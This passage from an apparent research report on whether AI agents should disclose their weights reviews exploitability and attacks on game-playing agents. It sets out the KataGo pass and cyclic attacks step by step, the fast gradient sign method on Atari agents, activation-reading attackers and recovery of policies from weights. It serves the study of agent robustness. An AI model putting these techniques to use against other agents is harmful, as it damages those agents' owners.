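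More compact methods work for some larger games, but not the largest. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and by 2011 researchers could calculate a policy's exact exploitability in it. The no-limit version has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points and Go about 10¹⁷⁰, according to *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022). No computer can go through that many one by one.

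Developers train networks through self-play, in which a policy plays against copies of itself and shifts towards whatever wins. This may not lead to a minimax strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that mostly plays rock will shift to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock.

Martin and Sandholm give an even simpler example. A chooses a number x, B chooses a number y, and B pays A the product xy. At the equilibrium, both numbers are 0. Suppose both players start elsewhere and repeatedly take a small step of size η in whichever direction helps them:

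x becomes x + ηy, and y becomes y − ηx.

From x = 1 and y = 0, B first lowers y below 0. A negative y makes A lower x, and once x is negative, B raises y again. The players circle the equilibrium indefinitely and drift slowly outwards, because each step multiplies x² + y², the squared distance from the equilibrium, by 1 + η². Neither player gets closer to a safe policy, even though each adjusts sensibly to the other's current choice.

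Rudolph and colleagues warn that in games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, simple self-play can end with a policy that is as exploitable as possible. One remedy is fictitious play, in which each new policy is a best response to the average of the earlier ones, and that average approaches an equilibrium. Another is regularization, which penalizes a policy for moving too far from a reference policy. In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) call regularization the successful remedy for cycling. One regularization method provably converges to an equilibrium, while another converges only to a point where some exploitability remains. These guarantees apply to idealized versions of the algorithms, which a network trained on a limited number of games can only approximate.

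Rudolph and colleagues measured how close training comes to an unexploitable policy by testing seven methods on five games, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each game had between about 6 million and 27 million situations a player could face, few enough to calculate exploitability exactly in under two minutes. Over 7,000 training runs, well-tuned versions of fairly simple methods usually did best. In one game, a more elaborate method found an exact equilibrium in some runs but not in others with the same settings. An owner therefore cannot tell how exploitable a policy is just from how it was trained.

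Self-play also limits what a network learns about because, as Timbers and colleagues point out, the network trains mainly on positions from its own games. An opponent can use legal moves to lead it into very different positions, where its judgments may be poor.

### Estimating exploitability with a trained opponent

When exact calculation is impossible, researchers can train an opponent to beat one particular policy and see how well it does. The method of Timbers and colleagues combines training with a search through possible continuations:

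1. The researchers freeze A's policy.
2. When it is B's turn, B estimates anything it cannot see. If A raises nine times in ten with a strong hand and one time in ten with a weak one, and the two hands are equally common, a raise means that A has a strong hand with 90% probability.
3. B simulates many continuations from the current position. For its own moves, B relies on a network's suggestions and on the results of earlier simulations. For A's moves, B runs A's policy.
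4. B chooses a move according to how often the search explored each option.
5. Training adjusts B's network to predict the search's choices and the final result of the game, which improves the next search.
6. After training, the researchers measure B's average payoff against A.

In step 3, B needs to run A's policy on positions B chooses, which is gray-box access. Timbers and colleagues note that B could use an approximation of A's policy instead, though the resulting opponent would be weaker.

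If π̂ is the policy that B ends up with, then

u_B(π̂, π_A) − v_B ≤ e(π_A),

because no policy can earn more than a best response. The result is therefore a lower bound on exploitability. A high score proves that A has a weakness, but a low score may only mean that B's training failed. In small games where the exact answer was known, the method found between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exploitability of roughly trained policies.

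In 2022, Timbers and colleagues applied the method to two Go agents they had trained in the manner of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi through self-play. In the first runs, the trained opponent won roughly 20% of its games against one agent and 40% against the other. These scores did not show that either agent was exploitable, since an opponent that alternates colors can win about half its games by running a copy of the agent it faces.

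They then trained the opponent in stages. It first learned to beat a version of AlphaZero that searched only one continuation per move, then versions that searched 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. After this training, it won around 90% of its games. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, it averaged about 0.8 a game, so the exploitability was at least 0.8 out of a possible 1. The weakness had existed during the first runs, but the training had not exposed it. Each experiment used about 130 specialized chips, though for only an eighth as many training steps as the original AlphaZero setup.

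Results from poker also show how far a lower bound can fall short. Slumbot was a strong program for two-player no-limit hold'em. Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand against a reconstruction of its 2016 version, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets. Earlier researchers had attacked the original with a simpler method designed for poker. That method won 522 or 763, depending on the bets it could make, but as much as 4,020 when it could only check or call until the third betting round. Slumbot would have lost far less in that last case by folding every hand, which loses 750 on average.

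A more recent example is *Solly*, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that opponents trained against an early version earned about 1.0 a round, while those trained against later versions earned about 0.25, out of a possible 2. The later versions were evidently harder for this type of opponent to exploit, though a better attack might still earn more.

Exploitability also does not measure how hard a flaw is to find. Timbers and colleagues compared two policies for Leduc poker with exploitabilities of 1 and 1.01. One always folded, and the other came from a few rounds of an algorithm that gradually approaches an equilibrium. A trained opponent took longer to learn to exploit the second. This difference matters as much as the size of the loss to an owner deciding whether to disclose a policy, because disclosure can make a well-hidden flaw easier to find.

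### Strong policies can be exploitable

A policy can beat every normal opponent and still lose badly to one specialist. Results in games are often non-transitive, so A may beat B and B may beat C while C beats A. Rating systems such as Elo summarize results against the opponents a player has met, so a player's rating does not reflect this weakness if none of those opponents was a specialist.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how an exploitable policy can even do better than a safe one. Suppose most opponents play scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter of the time each. Against them, A's rock-heavy policy earns

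(1/2 × 1/4) − (1/4 × 1/4) + (1/4 × 0) = 1/16,

or about 0.06 a round, while the uniform policy earns 0. An owner who judged the two policies by their results would choose the rock-heavy one. But if A then disclosed it, an opponent could switch to paper, and A's payoff would fall from 0.06 to −0.25. The total cost of disclosure would be about 0.31 a round, more than the exploitability of 0.25, because A would also lose what it had been earning from the opponent's mistakes.

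Even a minimax strategy can earn less once opponents know it. In poker, it often profits from opponents' mistakes, and opponents who study it may stop making them. Its owner would still get at least the value of the game.

Timbers and colleagues saw a possible case of non-transitivity in Go. One of their two agents won only 23.25% of its games against the other, but the trained opponent beat this weaker agent 20% of the time and the stronger one 40%. They concluded that the weaker agent was less exploitable. The evidence is thin, since both figures come from the early runs in which the trained opponent did worse than a copy of the victim would have. The attacks on stronger Go programs offer much clearer examples of specialists that beat a superhuman player.

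### When being known is an advantage

In a zero-sum game, A cannot get more than the value of the game by disclosing its policy to an opponent who responds well. Conitzer explains that A's best public commitment is a minimax strategy. In other games, A can gain by committing to a policy and letting B see it before B acts. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, with A as the leader and B as the follower.

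Lecture slides from Duke University illustrate the gain with the following game. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B plays L | B plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays U** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **A plays D** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the players choose at the same time, A does better with U whatever B does, getting 2 instead of 1 if B plays L and 4 instead of 3 if B plays R. B can predict this and plays L, so A gets 2. If A commits to D and B sees this, B's best response is R, and A gets 3. A gains by revealing a policy that looks worse in every column because the commitment changes B's best response.

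The commitment has to be binding. Conitzer points out that merely announcing D would not work. A would get 1 more by switching back to U whatever B did, so B would expect the switch and play L. Disclosed weights can give A this advantage only if B can verify that A will use them.

A can do better still with a random policy. If A plays U with probability p, B expects p from L and 1 − p from R, so R is the better reply whenever p is below 1/2. A then gets 4p + 3(1 − p), which is 3 + p. With p = 0.49, A gets 3.49. At exactly 1/2, B is indifferent between L and R, and A gets 3.5 if B chooses R but only 1.5 if B chooses L.

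This gain also requires private randomness. Suppose A publishes the even mixture but B can see the result of the draw. B plays L when the draw is U and R when it is D, so A gets 2 half the time and 3 the other half. A's average is 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get by committing to D.

*Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) shows that the tie at 1/2 is typical. If a game's payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, then with probability 1 the leader has a single best commitment, and if that commitment is random, the follower has another best response that would leave the leader worse off. The leader can usually avoid the tie by adjusting the probabilities slightly, which lowers its payoff very little, but a follower who makes small mistakes can still greatly reduce the leader's payoff. With p = 0.49, B gives up only 0.02 by playing L instead of R, while A's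 payoff falls from 3.49 to 1.49. With p = 0.4, A gets 3.4 if B plays R, and B would give up 0.2 by playing L. An owner who is unsure how carefully B will respond might prefer p = 0.4.

Security planners have used this idea. Bulinski and colleagues mention systems that schedule airport security, air marshals and coast guard patrols on the assumption that an attacker can learn the probabilities. An attacker who learns them still does not know where the guards will be on a given day.

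The advantage of leading is fairly general in two-player games. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove that the leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as its equilibrium payoffs when both players move at once. Most of their conclusions fail with three or more players, so an agent that reveals its policy to several counterparts cannot rely on this result.

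Private randomness can also keep a leader from earning trust. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each make $20,000. If it defects, Bob takes the $100,000. Alice can pay $2,000 to analyze the robot before deciding. When the analysis lets her predict what the robot will actually do, Alice and Bob can both do better in equilibrium than if she refused to lend.

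The outcome changes if Alice learns only the robot's probabilities. Bob can then submit a robot that cooperates just often enough for her to lend. If it cooperates with probability q, she breaks even, leaving aside the cost of the analysis, when

20q − 100(1 − q) = 0,

which gives q = 5/6, or about 83%. At that rate she expects to make nothing from the loan and cannot recover the $2,000, so she has no reason to analyze the robot. Without an analysis, Bob would send a robot that always defects, and Alice refuses to lend. Bob would do better if he could not keep the robot's random draws private.

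## Adversarial policies against game-playing agents

An adversarial policy is trained to beat one particular opponent, the victim, using only moves that any player could make. It need not play well against anyone else, and some of the most successful adversarial policies play very badly. These policies are the clearest evidence that strong policies have exploitable flaws, which is the first premise of the argument against disclosure.

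### Training against a frozen victim

Suppose B wants to beat A, whose weights no longer change, so that A is simply part of B's environment. Write P(s′ | s, a, b) for the probability that the game moves from situation s to situation s′ when A does a and B does b. From B's side, the game then changes according to

P_B(s′ | s, b) = Σ_a π_A(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b).

B can play A many times instead of calculating the sum. It receives a positive reward for each win and a negative one for each loss, and an ordinary learning algorithm makes the actions that led to wins more likely.

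B can refine a single trick over millions of games against a frozen victim, because the victim never learns to counter it, whereas an opponent in self-play would.

### Robots that win by lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tried this on simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies*. The victims were networks that other researchers had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. The attackers had only black-box access to the victims and trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

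In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid blocker tries to stop a humanoid runner from reaching a finish line. A normal blocker, trained by self-play, beats the runner 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker wins 86% of the time and never stands up. It crumples to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. Adversarial policies in a penalty shootout game also win without standing up.

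Sumo was harder for the attacker because a player that falls over loses. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the attacker won 62% and 45% of the time, less than a normal opponent did.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the runner falls simply because it never met such a strange opponent in training. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, so strangeness alone does not explain the attacker's success in those games. In the penalty shootout, such opponents won 30% to 50% of games, so strangeness may explain a good part of the attacker's success there.

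The researchers then blinded the runner by replacing its view of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position. This raised the normal blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%, but against the adversarial blocker, the blinded runner won 99% of games. The attack therefore works almost entirely through what the runner sees. An ideal decision-maker never does worse for having more information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help, but this network did much worse when it could see the adversarial blocker.

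The attack was also much weaker in a version of sumo with four-legged robots, where the attacker's body position supplied 15 of the numbers in the victim's observation, compared with 24 for the humanoids. The robots differ in other ways too, so this only suggests that attacks are weaker when the attacker controls fewer of the numbers the victim observes. If this holds more widely, an agent that reads long free-form messages will be easier to attack than one that reads only a price.

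None of these victims was superhuman, and a small error in one joint can topple a walking robot. Go programs don't have this physical weakness, and the best ones play far better than any human.

### How the KataGo attack works

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Timbers and colleagues had attacked weaker Go agents, which Wang and colleagues estimated to be somewhere between the level of the top 300 human players and slightly above the best human player.

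KataGo's network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible next move, along with an estimate of the chance of winning. A tree search then uses the network to look ahead. Starting from the current position, the search walks down through possible continuations until it reaches one it has not examined, which it evaluates and adds to the tree. At each step it follows the move c with the highest value of

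V(c) + α · p(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)).

Here V(c) is the average estimated chance of winning over the positions examined so far after c, and p(c) is the network's probability for c. N is the number of positions in the tree from the current one onwards, n(c) is the number from c onwards, and α is a constant. The first term favors moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favors moves that the network rates highly but the search has explored little. Each walk is called a visit, so the number of visits per move measures how much the program searches before playing. KataGo usually plays the move it has examined most.

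On the opponent's turns, an ordinary search applies the same rule in reverse, as if the opponent judged positions exactly as KataGo does. That makes sense in self-play, but an attacker needs to predict the victim's mistakes. Like Timbers and colleagues, Wang and colleagues therefore used the victim's own policy on its turns, in two main variants:

- The sampling variant runs the victim's network on the position and draws a move from its probabilities. This predicts a victim that plays without search exactly, but underestimates one that searches.
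- The recursive variant runs a complete search on the victim's behalf. This predicts a searching victim much better, but multiplies the cost by the victim's number of visits. An attacker with 600 visits facing a victim with 4,096 would need about 2.5 million network evaluations for a single move.

They trained with the sampling variant and used the recursive one to measure the benefit of better predictions. An early version of the attacker won more often with the recursive variant. It made no difference for the final version against victims with up to 128 visits, but it corrected some of the attacker's mistakes against victims that searched much longer.

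The attacker learned only from its own turns in games against KataGo, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its network was small, needing about one forty-eighth as much computation per position as KataGo's. Although KataGo's weights are public, the researchers started the attacker from random weights so that the attack would require only gray-box access.

An attacker that starts out playing randomly loses every game to KataGo, so it has little to learn from. Training its network to predict details such as who would own each point on the board helped it learn even from defeats. The attacker also followed a curriculum, using networks that KataGo's developers had published from many stages of its training. It began against an early, weaker network and moved to the next once it won more than half its games.

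### The pass attack

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group. A player who fills every empty point next to an enemy group captures it and removes it from the board. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores their own stones on the board plus the empty areas that only their stones border.

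The first attacker secures one corner of the board and leaves a few stones scattered through the area that KataGo dominates. KataGo could easily capture these stones, and two human players would normally agree to remove them before counting. The rules used for computer Go don't include this step. An empty area that borders stones of both colors counts for neither player, so KataGo has to capture the stray stones before it can score the area. Instead, it passes. The attacker then passes too, which ends the game, and the attacker wins because its corner is worth more points than the area KataGo can still count.

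This attacker won 99.9% of its games against the latest KataGo network playing without search, which is about as strong as a weak professional. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% every time, and on average it predicted a win by about 134 points when it was about to lose by 86.

Training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, so the flaw appears to take very little computation to find. Wang and colleagues argue that such a victory is more than a technicality, because KataGo had trained under these scoring rules, and they had configured it to use them and switched off its options for playing in a more human way.

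However, this flaw is easy to remove. With only 8 visits per move, KataGo lost just 15% of games to the sampling attacker, and with 32 visits it stopped losing to this trick. Forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result also defeats the attack. The researchers added that rule and repeated the whole training process to look for other weaknesses in KataGo.

### The cyclic attack

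The new curriculum had 28 stages. The attacker first played networks without search, from a small, early one up to the latest. It then faced the latest network with increasing search, from 2 visits per move up to 131,072, and had to win 75% of its games to advance.

The resulting attack works roughly as follows.

1. The attacker places a small group of stones in one part of the board, where the group looks doomed.
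2. KataGo surrounds it. The surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker gradually builds a second wall around the outside of the ring, often with moves that KataGo ignores because it is already so strong in that area.
4. The attacker fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures all of it at once.

Losing so many stones reverses the result. In one game that an expert on the team analyzed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. The attacker started its small group on move 20 and began the outer wall on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In such games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

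KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that networks like KataGo's have trouble judging groups that loop around and connect to themselves, which are rare in normal play. Tests on individual positions support this. The researchers broke rings of stones by changing the color of a single stone or a pair of neighboring ones. This barely affected the game otherwise, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered boards very differently.

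The table gives the attacker's results against the latest network without the added passing rule. The attacker always used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the adversary's true win rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, which is high against a superhuman opponent even at the lower end.

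This attack took much more compute to train, about 2,223 processor-days, or 14% of KataGo's own training. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much compute as KataGo, already won 94% of its games against KataGo playing at 4,096 visits with the passing rule.

Longer search helped KataGo. In ten positions where it had made a losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000. But the attacker had also learned to set deeper traps. On average, the decisive mistake came about 6 moves before the capture when KataGo had 1,600 visits, and about 8 moves before when it had ten million. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move every time when given a billion.

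Both attackers are poor Go players. One of the researchers, a novice, beat the pass attacker overwhelmingly and the cyclic attacker by a smaller margin. The cyclic attacker also played over 2,300 games against the public on a Go server, which ranked it at about novice level. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than a human's, which may have lost it some games, though Wang and colleagues doubt that this made much difference.

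The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet amateurs beat the attacker. The attacker is therefore not just a stronger Go program trained with less compute.

### How far this supports the first premise

On the scale used for the agents of Timbers and colleagues, KataGo's exploitability is at least about 0.95 out of 1 at 4,096 visits, and at least about 0.44 at ten million. So at least one policy has a very large flaw even when it plays well enough to beat any human.

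KataGo seems to have several flaws. Removing the pass trick exposed the cyclic flaw, and partway through training, the cyclic attacker was winning in a different way, because KataGo let a large group run out of empty neighboring points. However, this evidence concerns only one program and its earlier versions. The cyclic attack has some success against other Go programs, but they learned in a similar way, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

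The results also provide little evidence of how much seeing the weights would help an attacker, because the attackers had only gray-box access and saw neither the weights nor the gradients (how small changes in the input would change the output). An owner who keeps the weights secret but lets a counterpart test the network freely therefore still gives the counterpart enough access for an attack like this one.

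It's less clear that an opponent could have found the flaw just by playing. The cyclic attacker trained on about a million games and queried the victim's network throughout its search in each one. A counterpart that meets an agent only in real transactions would have far fewer chances. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as a practice partner since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited either weakness. Once the attack existed, a Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and beat KataGo without a computer's help, so a flaw that is hard to discover may still be easy for others to use once someone has found it.

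Go is a zero-sum game, so we can't infer from the attack how often a counterpart with partly shared interests would want to exploit a flaw.

### Attacks on other agents

Later work tested whether the problem extends beyond Go and simulated robots. In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained agents for competitive Pokémon battles, in which each side commands two creatures at a time and both sides choose their moves simultaneously. Their best agent, which played with a single fixed team, won matches against a player who had qualified for the World Championships. They then trained an exploiter against the strongest agent from each of four training setups, which used from 1 to 30 teams. After 3 million steps, each exploiter won about 100% of its games against its target.

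The exploiters had a head start because they began as a network trained to imitate human players. Angliss and colleagues don't report how the exploiters did against other opponents, so they may have been good players in general rather than good only at beating this agent. The best agent won only two of five matches against an advanced player, so it was not superhuman. But even without access to the agent's network, strong human testers also adapted to it and beat it after enough games in a row.

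An attacker does not have to be one of the players. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) placed neutral units in battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. These units fought for neither side, but could move around and be seen. They had no access to the victims' networks or rewards, and received the result of a battle only when it ended. The researchers rewarded them for damage to the victims and for delays to the victims' task, and trained a second network to estimate how much each moment had contributed to the result.

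With the bystanders present, the victims' win rate fell from 100% to 4% in a duel between single soldiers and from 95% to 8% in a battle of eight against eight. In the larger battle, bystanders trained with a more conventional reward lowered the win rate by only about 20 percentage points, compared with about 80 for the new method in the same comparison, so most of the damage came from what the bystanders had learned to do rather than from the mere presence of an extra unit. These victims had only learned to beat the game's built-in computer player, a much lower standard than KataGo's. Even so, the result suggests that if B passes A's weights on, or A publishes them, a third party that never deals with A could use them to disrupt A's work.

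Designing an attack may also be getting easier. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the attacker's reward. GPT-4o proposed four reward formulas at a time, the researchers briefly trained an attacker with each, and GPT-4o then picked the best formula and wrote four more. The search took only four rounds and 32 calls to GPT-4o. The researchers then trained the attackers further on the moments when a mistake would harm the victim most.

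Jiang and colleagues used the same kinds of robot contest as the 2019 work. Their attackers succeeded in 65% of games in sumo, 85% in You Shall Not Pass and 91% in the penalty shootout. When they ran the 2019 method, which rewards only winning, the rates were 37%, 51% and 68%. Most of the gain came from the rewards that GPT-4o wrote, and the extra training added about 5 points. The comparison probably overstates the improvement, because Gleave and colleagues had reported 86% in You Shall Not Pass with the 2019 method. On the other hand, a current model would probably write better rewards than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

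Some strong agents hold up against this kind of attack. Solly, the Liar's Poker agent, won 48% of 100 hands against elite human players in a small two-player version of the game. *Beyond Reasoning* reports that it won 44% of 1,000 hands against an opponent trained to beat it. Solly's training aims for an equilibrium, and its game is tiny compared with Go, so an attacker probably had fewer unusual situations to exploit. The attacker was a small network trained for a million steps, but one with hidden layers four times as large did no better.

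A successful attack is harder to define outside zero-sum games. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) studies a game in which the players do well by collecting coins together. An attacker rewarded for the victim's losses refused to collect any, and every victim scored zero. That score tells us nothing about the victim, because no policy could have done better with such a partner.

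The researchers then required the attacker to play in a way that would make sense with at least one possible partner. A victim that earned 240 with a copy of itself earned only 4.6 with this attacker. The victim had learned to rely on both players moving clockwise around each other, and the attacker didn't move that way.

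## What access to the weights adds to an attack

The attackers that beat KataGo could run its network on any position but had no access to its weights. Their success therefore does not show whether disclosing the weights makes flaws easier to find, which is the second premise of the argument against disclosure. That depends on what a counterpart can do with the weights that it could not do by playing the agent or studying a similar one.

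### What a counterpart gains

If A's owner gives B the weights, B can query the network in private as often as it likes. In ordinary dealings, B gets one answer per transaction, A's owner sees every attempt, and a failed attempt may cost B money.

B can also simulate A before and during their meeting. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the pass attacker won only 15% of games once KataGo examined 8 positions per move, because the attacker predicted KataGo's replies from the network alone. When the same attacker ran KataGo's full search to predict each reply, it won 88%. To do this, B would need to know A's search settings as well as its weights.

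The weights also let B compute gradients and read the network's internal activations, which may reveal what information the network has extracted from its input and what it is about to do. B needs white-box access to get gradients and activations, but gray-box access is enough for private queries and simulation.

Most experiments test one or two of these advantages at a time. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested attacks that use gradients on agents that play Atari games. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) tested attacks that use activations in simulated football. The table lists what the attacker or reader could use in each of the main experiments.

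| Study | Setting | What the attacker or reader could use |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Go | Private queries and simulation |
| Timbers and colleagues | Go, chess and poker | Private queries and simulation |
| Huang and colleagues | Atari games | Gradients of the victim's network, or of a substitute |
| Casper and colleagues | Football | Activations and other internal outputs during play |
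| Crayton | Repeated games | The weights as a list of numbers, without running the network |

### Gradients and the Atari agents

To see why gradients are so useful, take a network that only computes a weighted sum of its n inputs:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. The score then rises by

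ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

The changes are tiny, but their effects add up. The Atari agents read four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, so n is 28,224. If every weight had the same size w, the attack would raise the score by 28,224εw. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only √28,224 × εw, or 168εw. Knowing the right directions would make the attack 168 times as strong.

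A real network is not a weighted sum, but it often behaves much like one over a small range. The attack that Huang and colleagues used, called the fast gradient sign method, therefore adds

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here θ is the weights, x is the observation and y is the network's probabilities for each action. J measures how far y is from full confidence in the action the network currently prefers, so raising J pushes the network away from that action. An attacker with the weights can calculate the slope of J for all 28,224 inputs with one forward and one backward pass through the network. An attacker who could only run the network would need about 28,225 queries to estimate the slopes one input at a time. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, consider gradient attacks the greatest threat to a network that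 the attacker can observe.

Huang and colleagues trained agents to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders with three learning algorithms. They trained five agents for each game and algorithm, kept up to three of the best, and averaged each result over ten runs. An attacker with the weights could often cut an agent's score by half or more by changing each pixel by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary image file stores only 256 levels of brightness, too few to record such a small change, so the attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the agent's software.

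Another version of the attack, which changed a few pixels by a large amount, did the most damage for the same total change. In Pong, the best such change drew a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball.

The researchers then tested attackers without access to the weights. One knew the game, the network's architecture and the training method, but calculated its changes on another agent trained from different random starting weights. Another did not know the training method either, and used an agent trained with a different algorithm. The attacks became weaker as the attacker knew less, but in most games even the least informed attacker could significantly lower the score, especially with larger changes. In most cases, the few-pixel attacks worked nearly as well without the weights.

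Access to the weights made these attacks stronger, but an attacker could do a lot of harm without it. The attacker's main resource was access to the game, which it could use to train a substitute for the victim. Researchers still commonly define a black-box attacker as having this access. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, assumes an attacker that cannot see the policy but can interact with its environment and build a substitute.

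In other studies, the attacker has even less information. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes earlier attacks that transferred between architectures, and others that did considerable harm when the attacker could see only actions and rewards. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) learns only from recordings of a task done safely, which need not come from the victim. B might find it harder to build a substitute for a bargaining agent, because B may not know what A's training rewarded.

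The Atari attackers could also alter anything the victim saw, which an opponent in Go cannot do. In the data exchange, B writes the message that A reads but does not control the rest of A's input. Text consists of separate words or parts of words, so B cannot shift every part of the message by 0.001. Gradients would only help B choose which substitutions to try.

### Activations and the football experiment

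Gradients help less when an attacker can influence the victim only by playing, because its moves affect the victim through the rules of the game, and it usually can't compute gradients through those rules. Casper and colleagues instead let their attackers observe the internal state of the victim's network during play.

The experiments used Google Research Football, a simulated soccer game in which each agent controls a team of 11. An agent sees the positions of the two teams, the ball and the active player as a stack of images, and chooses one of 19 actions. It receives a reward of 1 for scoring a goal, -1 for conceding one, and 0.1 for each tenth of the pitch it advances the ball.

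The researchers trained 20 victims for 50 million steps each. During the first half of its training, a victim played against a rule-based program and received a reward for varied play. During the second half, it played against another agent that had finished the first stage, with a penalty for varied play to make its behavior more consistent. The researchers then froze the victims and trained four kinds of attacker against them, again for 50 million steps:

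- The black-box attacker saw only the game.
- The action-and-value attacker also saw the victim's probabilities for its next action and the victim's estimate of how well it would do.
- The activation attacker saw the game and the activations in the layer from which the victim's network calculates those probabilities and that estimate.
- The full attacker saw all of this.

The action probabilities help an attacker anticipate the victim's next move. The victim's estimate of its own expected future reward helps because the game is close to zero-sum. The attacker's expected future reward is roughly the negative of the victim's (V_attacker ≈ −V_victim), so the attacker can largely use this estimate instead of learning its own. The activations summarize for the attacker what the victim's network has extracted from the images.

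All three attackers with inside information learned faster than the black-box attacker and finished with better results. The two that saw the activations did best, and after 5 million steps they matched the black-box attacker's results after 50 million. If inside information made no difference, a gap as large as the action-and-value attacker's would arise by chance about 0.6% of the time. For the other two, the figure is 0.002% or less.

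This tenfold saving may not mean that activations make a hidden flaw ten times easier to find. The attackers could observe the victim's internal state throughout every match, so part of their advantage probably came from anticipating its next action. The victim's network had also spent 50 million steps learning to interpret the images, and an attacker that read its activations could skip some of that learning. Casper and colleagues count any policy that makes the victim fail as adversarial, even if it would also beat other opponents, so some of their attackers may just have learned to play football sooner.

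B could use this method only if it knew what A was seeing. In the football game, both agents see the same pitch, so B could run a copy of A's network during the match and read the copy's activations. In a negotiation, A's input might include private instructions from its owner that B's copy would not have, so the copy's activations could differ from A's.

### Recovering a small program from its weights

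A counterpart could also try to work out the policy directly from the weights. Crayton tested whether a language model could do this for networks that play repeated games with two actions, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each network had 1,218 weights and received the opponent's previous action each round. It implemented a state machine, a small program that takes one action in each of its states and changes state according to what the opponent does. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last action, needs only two states.

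Crayton gave the weights to a mid-sized open model from DeepSeek, which had to answer in a single reply without running code. He compared each recovered program with the network on every sequence of opponent actions up to ten rounds long. The model recovered the program in 62 of 66 replies. It did equally well when Crayton disguised the networks by reordering and rescaling their hidden units. For networks trained by gradient descent, it was right in all 18 replies.

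A recovered program can give B a reason to trust A or a way to exploit it. Suppose A and B repeat the data exchange many times, and A's network plays either tit-for-tat or the more lenient tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Both programs always cooperate with a partner that always cooperates, so B could not tell from a record of unbroken cooperation which one it faces.

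B can learn from the recovered program which strategy A plays. If A plays tit-for-tat and another round is reasonably likely, B does best by cooperating every time, which gives both sides 2 a round. If A plays tit-for-two-tats, B does better by defecting every other round. B then averages 2.5 a round (alternating between 3 and 2), while A averages 0.5 (alternating between −1 and 2).

Once B knows the program, finding the best response is also fairly easy at this scale. For each of 20 games, Crayton gave the same model a description of the possible opponents and their probabilities. When the model could write its answer as a state machine, it found an optimal policy in all 20.

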